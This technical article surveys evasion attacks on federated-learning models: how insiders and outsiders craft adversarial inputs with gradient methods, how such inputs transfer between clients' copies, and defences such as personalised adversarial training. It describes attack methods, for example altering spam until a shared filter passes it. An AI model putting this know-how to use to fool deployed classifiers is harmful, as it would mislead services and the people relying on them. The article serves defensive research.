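# Evasion attacks and irregular queries against models trained by distributed learning

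## How jointly trained models are served and how a query can be tampered with

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. The parties, called clients, may be phones or organisations such as banks and hospitals. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the clients, each of them trains it a little further on its own records, and the server averages the resulting changes into a new model. Google introduced the method in 2016 and used it for its Gboard phone keyboard. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical training run across phones at 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 100,000 to 10 million devices taking part in total. When organisations train a model together, there are usually 2 to 100 of them.

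Once a model is trained, users send it queries and it returns predictions. An evasion attack causes a wrong prediction by altering the input to the trained model, without interfering with its training. How easily an attacker can do this depends on where the model runs and who handles the query before it reaches the model.

Both depend on how the data are divided among the parties. In horizontal federated learning, the clients hold different examples with the same features, as when hospitals have separate patients but similar records. In vertical federated learning, they hold different features of the same people, as when a bank and a telecom operator have different facts about the same citizens. Both examples come from *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

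### One query, three routes

Take a loan application that consists of 100 numbers, and a model that has to predict whether the applicant will repay.

Suppose first that several banks trained the model horizontally. In the usual arrangement, described in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), every client receives its own copy of the whole model at the end of training, and no central server has to run it for users. The bank that receives an application therefore runs the 100 numbers through its copy on its own computer. The applicant can tamper with the query by misstating some of the numbers. A rival bank from the same training group could do so too, through someone who applies on its behalf. The rival has no special access to the victim's computer, but it can test misstatements on its own identical model until one works.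 *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) distinguishes this internal attacker, who took part in training and knows the victim's model, from an external attacker, who has to train a substitute model and craft inputs on it. The external attacker's success depends on transferability, the degree to which an input crafted on one model misleads another.

In a vertical system the same application takes a longer way round. The bank holds 60 of the numbers and knows which past customers repaid; a telecom operator holds the other 40. Each party runs its share through a bottom model, a feature extractor whose output is a vector, or embedding. The operator sends its embedding to the bank, and the bank feeds both embeddings to a top model that makes the prediction:

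$$\hat{y} = g\big(f_A(x_A),\, f_B(x_B)\big)$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two shares of the features, $f_A$ and $f_B$ the bottom models, and $g$ the top model. The bank is the task party, since it holds the labels and makes the final prediction, and the operator is a data party. The bank receives a vector from the operator instead of its raw numbers, and a loan officer could not check what the vector means. The operator can therefore send any vector it likes, and some inputs from one party determine the prediction almost regardless of what the others supply. Every prediction also requires sending messages over a network. Li and colleagues describe a "middleman" who replaces or alters messages between clients and server during training. In a vertical system, a middleman could do the same for as long as the system answers queries.

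The banks might also keep their models separate. In federated inference, a server forwards the application to several banks. Each bank runs its own model and returns a probability of repayment, and the server averages the replies or takes a vote. A cheating applicant has to get wrong outputs from enough models to change the combined result, but any bank can also lie about its model's output.

The table sets out who can interfere on each route, assuming that nobody colludes and that nobody has broken into another party's computers.

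| Serving arrangement | Who | What they can alter | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy on each client | Outside user | The input, before the client reads it | The answer, if the client reveals it |
| | Fellow client | The input, by posing as an outside user | Every parameter of the model; its own data |
| | Interceptor on the channel | Nothing at prediction time, if the query stays on one machine | Model updates from training, if unencrypted |
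| | Training server | Nothing at prediction time | Every parameter of the model |
| Vertical, with embeddings | Outside user | Facts about themselves, before the parties record them | The final answer |
| | Data party (feature supplier) | Its own features and its own embedding | Its own bottom model and features |
| | Interceptor on the channel | An embedding in transit | The vectors that pass, if unencrypted |
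| | Task party (holder of the top model) | The final answer | The top model, its own bottom model, all embeddings |
| Combined answers from separate models | Outside user | The query | The combined answer |
| | Model holder | Its own answer | Its own model and the query |
| | Interceptor on the channel | The query or an answer in transit | Whatever passes, if unencrypted |
| | Combining server | The combined answer | The query and all answers |

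Ordinary encryption and message authentication protect against an interceptor, but not against a participant who signs and sends its own false message, so the harder cases in the table involve an insider.

### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and privacy attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a reference vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The two families that people most often confuse, poisoning and evasion, differ in timing. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training records or, in federated learning, sends the server a false model update. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker alters the sample that the finished model has to classify.

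In a backdoor attack, the attacker needs access to both the training data, to plant a pattern, and a later query, to add the same pattern and trigger a misclassification. In a privacy attack, the attacker uses a prediction, which may be correct, to learn something confidential, such as whether a certain person's record was in the training set (membership inference) or how the model works inside (model extraction). Other attacks on a deployed model aim only to slow it down or waste its energy.

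NIST (2025) lists six capabilities that an attacker may have, and places evasion under control of the testing data, with a variant for attackers who can only submit queries. The list covers the bank's applicant well, but none of its entries quite describes a telecom operator that sends a false embedding, because the operator alters neither the applicant's record nor the top model. The list has a similar gap for a bank that reports a false probability in federated inference. Both attacks count as evasion if classified by timing, since they corrupt a prediction without affecting training.

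Sources differ in how they label an attacker's knowledge. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the system's training data, architecture and settings, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. Grey-box covers everything in between, including an attacker who has the model's parameters but not its training data. Read strictly, this definition makes a fellow client a grey-box attacker, because it has never seen the other clients' records. Li and colleagues also call the typical client grey-box, but for a different reason. They reserve "white-box" for someone who can inspect the parameters of the current training round, and use "grey-box" for someone who can inspect the model at some particular state, possibly an old one. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2022) conclude in *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* that most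 attacks in federated learning are white-box, because clients have access to the weights. Their usage is more practical for evasion, because the standard methods for crafting an input require the model's parameters but not its training set.

A paper with "evasion" in its title may study poisoning. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers*, Wang, Sahay and colleagues (2023) study devices that jointly learn to recognise types of radio signal. Malicious devices use evasion techniques to perturb signals, train on them, and send the resulting updates to the server, which damages the shared model. This is poisoning, and Wang and colleagues say that they are not concerned with attacks at test time. In their defence, the server compares the models that devices send in and discards suspicious ones. Without advance knowledge of the attack, the defence reached an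 accuracy of about 74% where the clients' data had the same distribution and 62.5% where they did not, against 52% and 39% for earlier defences. These figures measure recovery from poisoned training, so they are not evidence of how the model would handle a crafted query.

The mix-up also appears in surveys. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that evasion is sometimes misclassified as data poisoning, but its defences against evasion include a method that screens out malicious clients by their models' outputs. That description matches the radio-signal work. Anyone comparing defences has to check at which stage the experimenters injected the crafted inputs.

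The two kinds of attack can also be combined. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker could corrupt training to make the finished model easier to evade, and they describe research on such combinations as speculative and largely unexplored.

### How an attacker computes a misleading input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The size of the alteration is often measured by the maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single feature. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest alteration the attacker may make under the chosen measure. The attacker may want any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

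Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a linear model why a tiny budget can be enough. Let the loan model compute a score $w^\top x$ from the 100 features, approve when the score is positive, and have weights that are all either +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who wants to raise the score adds 0.05 to each feature with a positive weight and subtracts 0.05 from each feature with a negative one, that is, adds $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every feature then contributes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, all in the same direction, and the score rises by

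$$w^\top \eta = 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 100 = 0.5$$

An application that scored −0.3 now scores +0.2, and the bank approves it. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel. If each feature moved up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, the score would typically change by only about 0.05, a tenth as much. The gap widens with the number of features $n$, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to $n$ and the random shift in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

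In a vertical system, the telecom operator controls 40 of the features, so it can move the score by 0.2 within the budget of 0.05. But the budget is meant to keep an alteration inconspicuous to someone who looks at the input, and nobody at the bank looks at the operator's input. The operator can therefore shift each of its features by 0.125 and move the score by the full 0.5. In this linear case, its embedding is a single number, so it could also just add 0.5 to that number.

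Neural networks have no single weight vector to read the signs from. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the gradient of the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that measures how wrong the model with parameters $\theta$ is about input $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient with respect to the input gives, for each feature, the direction in which a small change makes the loss grow. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step of full size in that direction:

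$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, altering the test images within a budget of 0.25 made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of them. A small neural network of the time misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

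The worked example is exact for linear models and gives the idea behind the method, but it does not settle why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, an explanation that has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested trained networks and found that an image and its gradient-sign counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the attack direction than along a random one.

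If the function bends, one long step is a crude way to climb it. Projected gradient descent takes many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ the projection that brings the result back inside the budget. With the maximum norm the projection is plain clipping: if a feature started at 0.40 and the budget is 0.05, any value above 0.45 goes back to 0.45. The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step and usually begins from a random point within the budget. Despite its name the procedure climbs the loss. For a targeted attack the attacker puts the desired class in place of $y$ and moves down instead.

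Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better. They added that isolated inputs with higher loss might still exist. The conjecture made projected gradient descent the standard benchmark for white-box attacks on images. Outside images, the formulas need adapting because an altered input must remain possible. For example, a malicious program must still run, and an applicant's number of children must be a whole number. NIST notes that methods carried over from continuous domains without such constraints produce infeasible examples.

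### Training against the attack, and measuring the result

The same mathematics yields the main defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the data as they are. Adversarial training looks for parameters with a low average loss after an attacker has done its worst to every example:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

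The inner maximum represents the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss under that perturbation low on average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, the trainer uses projected gradient descent to perturb each batch of examples, updates the model on the altered batch, and repeats. If the true inner maximum were small for an example, no perturbation within the budget could fool the model on it. But the trainer has only the strongest perturbation the attack found, so the guarantee depends on how good the search is. The guarantee also covers only the chosen set $\mathcal{S}$. Avent and colleagues caution that adversarial training typically protects against the type of perturbation used in training and may leave the model vulnerable to others.

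Experimenters report three quantities. Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of correct predictions on inputs altered by a stated attack, and it can be interpreted only alongside that attack and its budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker gets the intended result. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 applications correctly, and an attack reduces this to 400. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 40%. The success rate of an untargeted attack is 56% if the experimenter attacked only the 900 applications the model classified correctly (500 of 900), and 60% if the count includes all 1,000 (600 of 1,000). A targeted attack succeeds only when the model assigns the input to the attacker's desired class, so an attack with a low success rate can still cause many misclassifications.

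Robust accuracy is easy to overstate. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples made with their one-step method, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who takes forty smaller steps. NIST describes a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, so it asks for tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. It also describes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, so robust accuracy needs to be reported with accuracy on clean inputs.

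### What changes when every client has the model

A company that trains a model in its own data centre can keep the parameters private, so attackers must rely on queries or substitute models. Avent and colleagues argue that federated training removes this protection. The server has to send the model to the clients so they can train it, and any malicious client may therefore obtain the parameters and the gradients used in the formulas above. White-box attacks that use this information often reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained image classifiers to zero on standard benchmarks. Avent and colleagues conclude that federated learning increases the need for defences that work against white-box attacks.

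Mądry and colleagues' experiments are old and used centrally trained models, but they give some idea of how much keeping a model's parameters secret helps. Their adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, was 46% accurate against white-box projected gradient descent and 64% accurate against examples transferred from other models. On MNIST, the figures were 89% and 95%. Withholding the parameters therefore helped, but the CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than a third of the transferred examples.

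A phone keyboard that works offline carries its model with it however the maker trained it, and a determined phone owner can extract the model. For models like that, federated learning adds little exposure at prediction time. The argument that federated learning exposes the model is stronger for the banks, which could otherwise have left the model with a single operator and sent it queries. A client that took part in one round months ago has an old version of the model, and whether its crafted inputs still work on the current version depends on transferability.

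The argument does not apply unchanged to the other two routes either. In federated inference, a model holder has only its own parameters, so it has to rely on transfer attacks against the other models. In a vertical system, a data party does not normally receive the top model. It also has less use for white-box gradients, because it supplies part of the model's input itself and no one checks how much it changes that part.

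## Attacks by a client that holds its own copy of the model

A client that intends to attack another client can behave perfectly well during training. Kim, Singh and colleagues, in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the example of a jointly trained spam filter. Suppose that 40 mail providers train one, and that one of them wants its own advertisements to reach the other providers' customers. It proceeds as follows:

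1. It takes part in training, sends honest updates computed from its own mail, and receives the finished filter.
2. It picks an advertisement that its copy of the filter correctly marks as spam.
3. It alters the advertisement by projected gradient descent until its own copy lets the message through.
4. It sends the altered message to customers of the other providers.

If the copies are identical and prepare their input in the same way, the third step tests the attack fully, because any message that passes the attacker's filter also passes the victim's. The victim sees only one message and none of the failed attempts. An attacker who cannot read a model's parameters has to probe it instead. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives 10,000 probes as a plausible number for a car's vision system.

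The server sees no evidence of the attack. The attacker prepares it on its own machine, after sending its last message to the server. Robust aggregation rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean limit the influence of client updates that lie far from the others, but this client's updates are honest. The server does not see the query either, since each provider runs its own filter, so the only trace is the altered message on the victim's computer. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, consider the attack practically impossible to prevent during training, because nothing distinguishes a benign client from a malicious one that behaves benignly.

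### Forty clients attacking one another

Kim and colleagues measured the attack with 40 clients whose data were uneven, and compared three training methods. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard method, every client ends up with the same model. In local training, each client learns only from its own data. In FedEM, a personalised method, clients train together but end up with different models.

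Two of their datasets, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, contain images. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, which they sorted into 16 classes by whether the person smiles, is male, wears glasses, and wears a hat. They used MobileNetV2, a compact image network, for both datasets. Every client attacked every other client with ten steps of untargeted projected gradient descent. For the external attacker, they trained a separate FedAvg model from a different random seed and used it to craft the inputs.

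| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Internal attack | External attack | CelebA: clean | Internal attack | External attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Local | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The attack columns give robust accuracy. An internal attacker reduced the shared FedAvg model's accuracy to zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the external attacker left it only two percentage points higher, but had the advantage of a substitute model trained by the same algorithm as the target. The gap between the attackers was wider on CelebA, and wider still on a third task, detecting fake news articles, where the FedAvg model's accuracy was 0.25 against the external attacker and 0.00 against the internal one.

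Local training looks robust on CIFAR-10 mainly because the models are poor. Their accuracy is only 38% without an attack, and it stays at 38% under an external one. Kim and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and on CIFAR-10 FedEM does fall between local training and FedAvg, with clean accuracy 17 points below FedAvg's. The trade-off does not appear on CelebA, where FedEM has the highest clean accuracy of the three methods and also resists both attackers better than FedAvg. The CelebA photographs were divided among the clients more realistically than the CIFAR-10 images, which were split artificially, and this may be why personal models suited the CelebA clients better.

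The columns are not strictly comparable, because Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's data but crafted the attacks from the attacker's data. A model adapted to the victim's images may misclassify some of the attacker's images even when they are unaltered. For local training and FedEM, the drop from clean to attacked accuracy therefore combines the effects of the attack and of unfamiliar data, and they report no figure that would separate the two.

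The attack was also fairly large. The budget was 4.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each of the ten steps moves a pixel value by at most 0.01, so no value can move by more than 0.1 in total. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and the largest possible alteration is

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$$

The budget of 4.5 can therefore limit the attack no earlier than the ninth step, and only if nearly every value has kept moving in the same direction. Spread evenly, it allows a change of about 0.08 per value. Many image experiments allow 8/255, or about 0.03, which comes to at most 1.7 in the $\ell_2$ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Kim and colleagues' attacker could make changes up to 2.6 times as large, so their robust accuracies should not be compared with results obtained at 8/255. However, searching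 for only ten steps makes the attack weaker. When Kim and colleagues gave the attacker more steps, the accuracy of the FedAvg and FedEM models fell further.

The fake news result calls for caution because the classifier's input was a vector of features that a language model had extracted from each article. A writer of fake news can use an altered vector only if some readable article produces it.

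### Why an attack carries over

Two measures help to explain these results. The first, gradient alignment, follows from a short calculation. Suppose the attacker takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of its own model's loss. For small steps, the victim's loss then rises by about

$$\Delta L_V \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_V\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two models' gradients at that input. If the gradients point the same way, the attacker does as well as it would with the victim's own model. At an angle of 60 degrees the loss rises half as much, and at a right angle the attack does nothing to a first approximation. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer* (2018) identifies the two factors in this formula, the alignment of the gradients and the size of the victim's gradient, as conditions that explain transfer.

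Kim and colleagues report alignment on a scale where zero means identical gradients and higher values mean less alignment. On CIFAR-10, the average value between pairs of clients was 0 for FedAvg, 0.78 for FedEM and 1.31 for local training, the same order as in the attack results.

The second measure, inter-boundary distance, compares how far an input can travel in a given direction before each model changes its answer. Let $N_d(h, x)$ be the shortest distance along direction $d$ at which model $h$ stops giving the answer it gave at $x$. The inter-boundary distance between the attacker's model $h_A$ and the victim's model $h_V$ is

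$$I_d = \big|N_d(h_A, x) - N_d(h_V, x)\big|$$

The measure shows how differently the two models respond to attack when $d$ points towards an adversarial example, and how differently they classify ordinary inputs when $d$ points towards the nearest genuine example of another class. In the adversarial direction, Kim and colleagues found averages of 0 for FedAvg, 4.48 for FedEM and 24.0 for local training.

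Suppose that, in a given direction, the attacker's model changes its answer at a distance of 2 and the victim's at 2.5. The distance between the boundaries is 0.5, and a perturbation of length 3 fools both models. If the victim's boundary is at 9 instead, the distance between the boundaries is 7 and the same perturbation fails against the victim. But this distance is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which model's boundary is farther away. If the attacker's boundary is at 9 and the victim's at 2, the distance is again 7, but any perturbation long enough to fool the attacker's model in that direction also crosses the victim's boundary. The average over many pairs of clients is informative, but a large distance does not show that a particular victim is safe.

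### When the client cannot read its copy

A client may hold a model without being able to inspect it. Li, Gao and Wang point out that the maker of an app such as Gboard can encrypt or encapsulate the local training, and that breaking into the app would take far more work than joining the training group. Their attacker knows only its own training data. After training, it builds a surrogate model from that data and uses the surrogate to craft its inputs.

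The experiments divided CIFAR-10 equally among 100 clients and let the attack change each input value by at most 8/255. Among images that both models classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate after it, the transfer rate is the share that also fooled the federated model. With ResNet50, a widely used image network, a surrogate trained on the data of 20 clients gave a transfer rate of about 90%. With a small convolutional network, the rate was about 50%.

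A lone client at first succeeded much less often, around 3% of the time. When Li, Gao and Wang started the surrogate from a model already trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and added automatically varied copies of the client's images, the rate rose to 36% for one client and 48% for two. With AutoAttack, a stronger set of attack methods, three clients' data were enough to pass 80%. The surrogate was weaker when it was trained on data of the same kind that had not been used in the federated training. Sealing the model therefore makes a lone attacker's work harder, but a client with one hundredth of the data and standard tools still succeeded in about a third of the cases counted.

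The transfer rate depended on how the attackers trained the surrogate as well as on the data they used. A surrogate trained centrally on the whole dataset had a transfer rate of only 72% against the federated model. When the attackers split their pooled data by client and imitated federated training, the rate rose to as much as 99%. Li, Gao and Wang also found that transfer from a centrally trained surrogate fell when they divided the data among more clients, made the clients' data more uneven, or averaged more clients in each round. To compare the two models fairly, they stopped training both at 90% clean accuracy, so the figures describe models somewhat below their best accuracy.

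The experiments come with a supporting theorem that gives a lower bound on the cosine similarity between gradients. As printed, the bound grows in proportion to the number of training steps, but a cosine cannot exceed one, so the bound cannot hold for long training without some further restriction. The experiments are therefore the better evidence.

### A theorem about the clients' class mixes

If uneven data make attacks harder to transfer, a client's unusual data might protect it. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues try to prove such a relation in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (preprint, August 2026). They study FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that uses a penalty to keep each client's model close to the shared one during local training. The attacker's and victim's models start a round identical and diverge over $m$ local steps.

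Xiong and colleagues measure transferability by the gap between the two models' losses on the same adversarial example, $|L_A - L_V|$, where a smaller gap means better transfer. Let $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ be the shares of class $c$ in the attacker's and the victim's data. Their theorem reads, with the gradient terms abbreviated:

$$|L_A - L_V| \;\le\; \iota\eta\,\Big\|\sum_{c} \big(p_V(c) - p_A(c)\big)\Big\| \;+\; \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_l$$

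Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\iota$ is a limit on how fast the loss can change with the parameters, and $G_l$ is the largest gradient of the attacker's model $l+1$ steps before the end. The factor $b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma$ describes how fast the models can drift apart, where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$ is a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

The formula cannot be right as printed. Suppose 90% of the victim bank's borrowers repaid and 10% defaulted, while the attacker's data are split evenly. The sum inside the norm is then (0.9 − 0.5) + (0.1 − 0.5) = 0. It is zero for any data, because each client's shares add up to one, so the printed bound does not measure the difference between the clients. The proof ends with a product where the theorem has a plus sign. This version is worse, because a factor of zero would mean that the two clients always hold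 identical models.

The slip comes from a step that moves the gradient outside the sum over classes, as if it were the same for each class. If the gradients stay inside, the same argument gives

$$|L_A - L_V| \;\le\; \iota\eta\,\Big(\sum_{c} \big|p_V(c) - p_A(c)\big|\Big)\, \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\, G_l$$

and the two banks now differ by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. This is the $L_1$ distance, which Xiong and colleagues use in their experiments, so it is probably what they meant. The repaired version still assumes that examples of a given class look alike at every client. Two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses and different scanners would have a distance of zero, although their models could differ a good deal.

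Even when repaired, the theorem guarantees that an attack transfers only if the bound on the gap between the two models' losses is small enough, and a larger bound does not imply that the attack fails. A classifier with ten classes is certain to be wrong if it gives the true class a probability below one tenth, which corresponds to a loss above 2.3. Suppose an adversarial example has a loss of 5 on the attacker's copy. If the bound on the gap is 1, the victim's loss is at least 4, so the attack is certain to transfer. If the bound is 6, the victim's loss may be anywhere between 0 and 11, and the theorem gives no reason to expect either success or failure.

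The bound is also usually large, because the factor $b$ exceeds one whenever $\gamma$ is larger than $\mu$ and then compounds with every local step. At $b = 1.1$, a hundred steps multiply the oldest gradient term by more than 12,000. The theorem can show that a client is at risk if its data closely resemble the attacker's, but it cannot show that a client with different data is safe.

The experimental results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Xiong and colleagues found that the loss gap grew with the $L_1$ distance between class mixes, with moderate rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5. Separately, they found that the attack succeeded less often as the distance between the two models' parameters grew. But 100-step attacks at 8/255 on undefended FedProx models reduced accuracy to below 1% on both collections, with two different networks,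 whether the data were even or uneven. They report that attacks were slightly less effective on uneven data, but any difference was under one percentage point.

This seems to conflict with Li, Gao and Wang's finding that uneven data reduce transfer. The likely reason for the difference is that their attacker trained a surrogate from scratch, whereas a FedProx attacker begins each round with the same parameters as its victim. Differences in data then have only a few local steps to make the models diverge.

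### Making the copies differ on purpose

Outside federated learning, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a company selling a model should give each buyer a different copy. One of their methods uses a secret random number to generate a small added component that creates steep peaks and dips in the model's output. An attacker's search leads to the nearest of these, which are in different places in each buyer's copy. On German traffic signs, only 0.5% of adversarial examples found on one copy worked on another, compared with 6.5% for copies trained separately with different randomness. The altered copies lost about half a percentage point of clean accuracy on the signs and about two points on CIFAR-10.

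The 6.5% transfer rate is far below those in Li, Gao and Wang's experiments, probably in large part because of the attack method. Zhang and colleagues' buyers could see only the predicted class, so they used searches that start with a large alteration and shrink it until it barely fools the model. An input that barely fools one copy can easily fail on another whose decision boundary is slightly different. A buyer who stopped shrinking the alteration earlier would leave more margin for such differences.

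The method also depends on hiding the parameters from the buyers, in secure hardware or behind a remote service. A federated client normally receives its parameters to train them, so it could look for the added component and remove it. In personalised federated learning, the training itself makes the copies differ instead.

FedEM assumes that the clients' data are mixtures of a few underlying distributions, three in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The clients jointly train one component model for each distribution, and client $c$ combines them with its own weights:

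$$h_c = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m$$

In each round, a client estimates which distribution each of its examples came from, updates its weights and the components accordingly, and sends the components, but not the weights, to the server for averaging. Another client therefore has all three components and lacks only the victim's weights, which are three numbers that add up to one. This leaves little for an attacker to guess, which is consistent with the low accuracy of 0.13 that undefended FedEM models kept under internal attack.

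Kim and colleagues' defence, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to FedEM. Every few rounds, each client replaces a share of its training data with adversarial examples made on its own current model, then continues training. The target share was one half in the main experiments. Some clients lack the computing power to make that many, so clients with spare capacity make extra, in amounts set to give each underlying distribution its intended proportion of adversarial examples. This helped most when few clients had ample computing power. The gains levelled off once adversarial examples made up about 30% of the data and clients used five steps to craft each one, so the full settings use more computation than necessary.

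The table compares pFedDef with federated adversarial training, in which all clients share one hardened model, and with adversarial training by each client alone.

| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10: clean | Internal attack | External attack | CelebA: clean | Internal attack | External attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Each client alone | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
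| pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

On CIFAR-10, the shared model lost little accuracy to the external attacker, but its accuracy fell to 0.30 against a fellow client. Inside knowledge makes a large difference here, unlike in the undefended case. Part of the gap may exist because the external attacker was weak. The substitute that Kim and colleagues describe is an ordinary FedAvg model, and one hardened in the same way as the target might produce stronger attacks.

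pFedDef raised accuracy against internal attacks from 0.30 to 0.48 on CIFAR-10, a relative gain of 60%, which is the minimum Kim and colleagues report. Accuracy nearly doubled on CelebA. It more than doubled on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, but only from 0.07 to 0.16, so the relative gain makes the improvement look larger than it was.

On CIFAR-10, pFedDef's accuracy was 14 points lower than the shared model's on clean inputs and 15 points lower against external attackers. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks come. If a share $q$ of all inputs are internal attacks and the rest are clean, the shared model is right in $0.80 - 0.50q$ of cases and pFedDef in $0.66 - 0.18q$, so pFedDef makes more mistakes in total when $q$ is below about 0.44. It could still be worth using if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary error, as it might for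 a bank. On CelebA the clean accuracies are the same, and a client that uses pFedDef against internal attackers loses only some protection against external ones.

Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to clients' models becoming more different from one another, but their measurements only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, the inter-boundary distance in the adversarial direction was 4.48 for FedEM and 32.7 for pFedDef, whereas gradient alignment was similar, at 0.78 and 0.85, with a spread between clients of about 0.5. When clients trained alone, adversarial training also increased the inter-boundary distance without changing alignment. One explanation is that adversarial training pushes every model's boundary away from the data, which increases the differences between boundaries even if the models remain vulnerable in much the same directions.

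This explanation also fits what happened when Kim and colleagues made the clients' data more alike. Plain FedEM became less robust to internal attacks, as expected if differences between models provide protection, while pFedDef became more robust. Hardening and personalisation both seem to contribute. On CIFAR-10, pFedDef's accuracy under internal attack (0.48) is close to the sum of the accuracies of the shared hardened model (0.30) and plain FedEM (0.13).

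A simpler way to make copies differ is for each client to train the shared hardened model for a few more rounds on its own data. Kim and colleagues found that this local tuning brought internal robustness to about the level of pFedDef, although clean accuracy eventually fell as the models overfitted. For a group that already runs federated adversarial training, local tuning is the obvious first thing to try.

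*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies personalisation to large pre-trained models. The clients share and average a small set of add-on parameters that help the model to extract features from adversarial examples, and each client keeps its final classifier private. In preliminary tests on uneven data, keeping the classifier private gave higher average clean and robust accuracy than sharing it. The paper considers a white-box attacker and a grey-box attacker who knows only the public pre-trained model. A malicious client falls between the two, because it also has the shared add-on parameters but not the other clients' classifiers. A training group would most want to know this client's success rate.

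### Attackers who pool several models

Giving each client a different copy of the model protects them only as long as an attacker cannot collect many copies. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023), a follow-up to the work on sellers and buyers, distinguishes a replication attack, which needs only the attacker's own copy, from a collusion attack, which combines information from several copies. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack success rate rose gradually with the number of colluding buyers.

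Kim and colleagues tested collusion among up to three clients, each with data from a different underlying distribution. Each client computed a perturbation for the same image, and the attackers averaged the perturbations. Plain FedEM models became easier to fool as more attackers joined. The pFedDef models resisted the attacks well, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the defence would also withstand an attacker who tries many different component weights.

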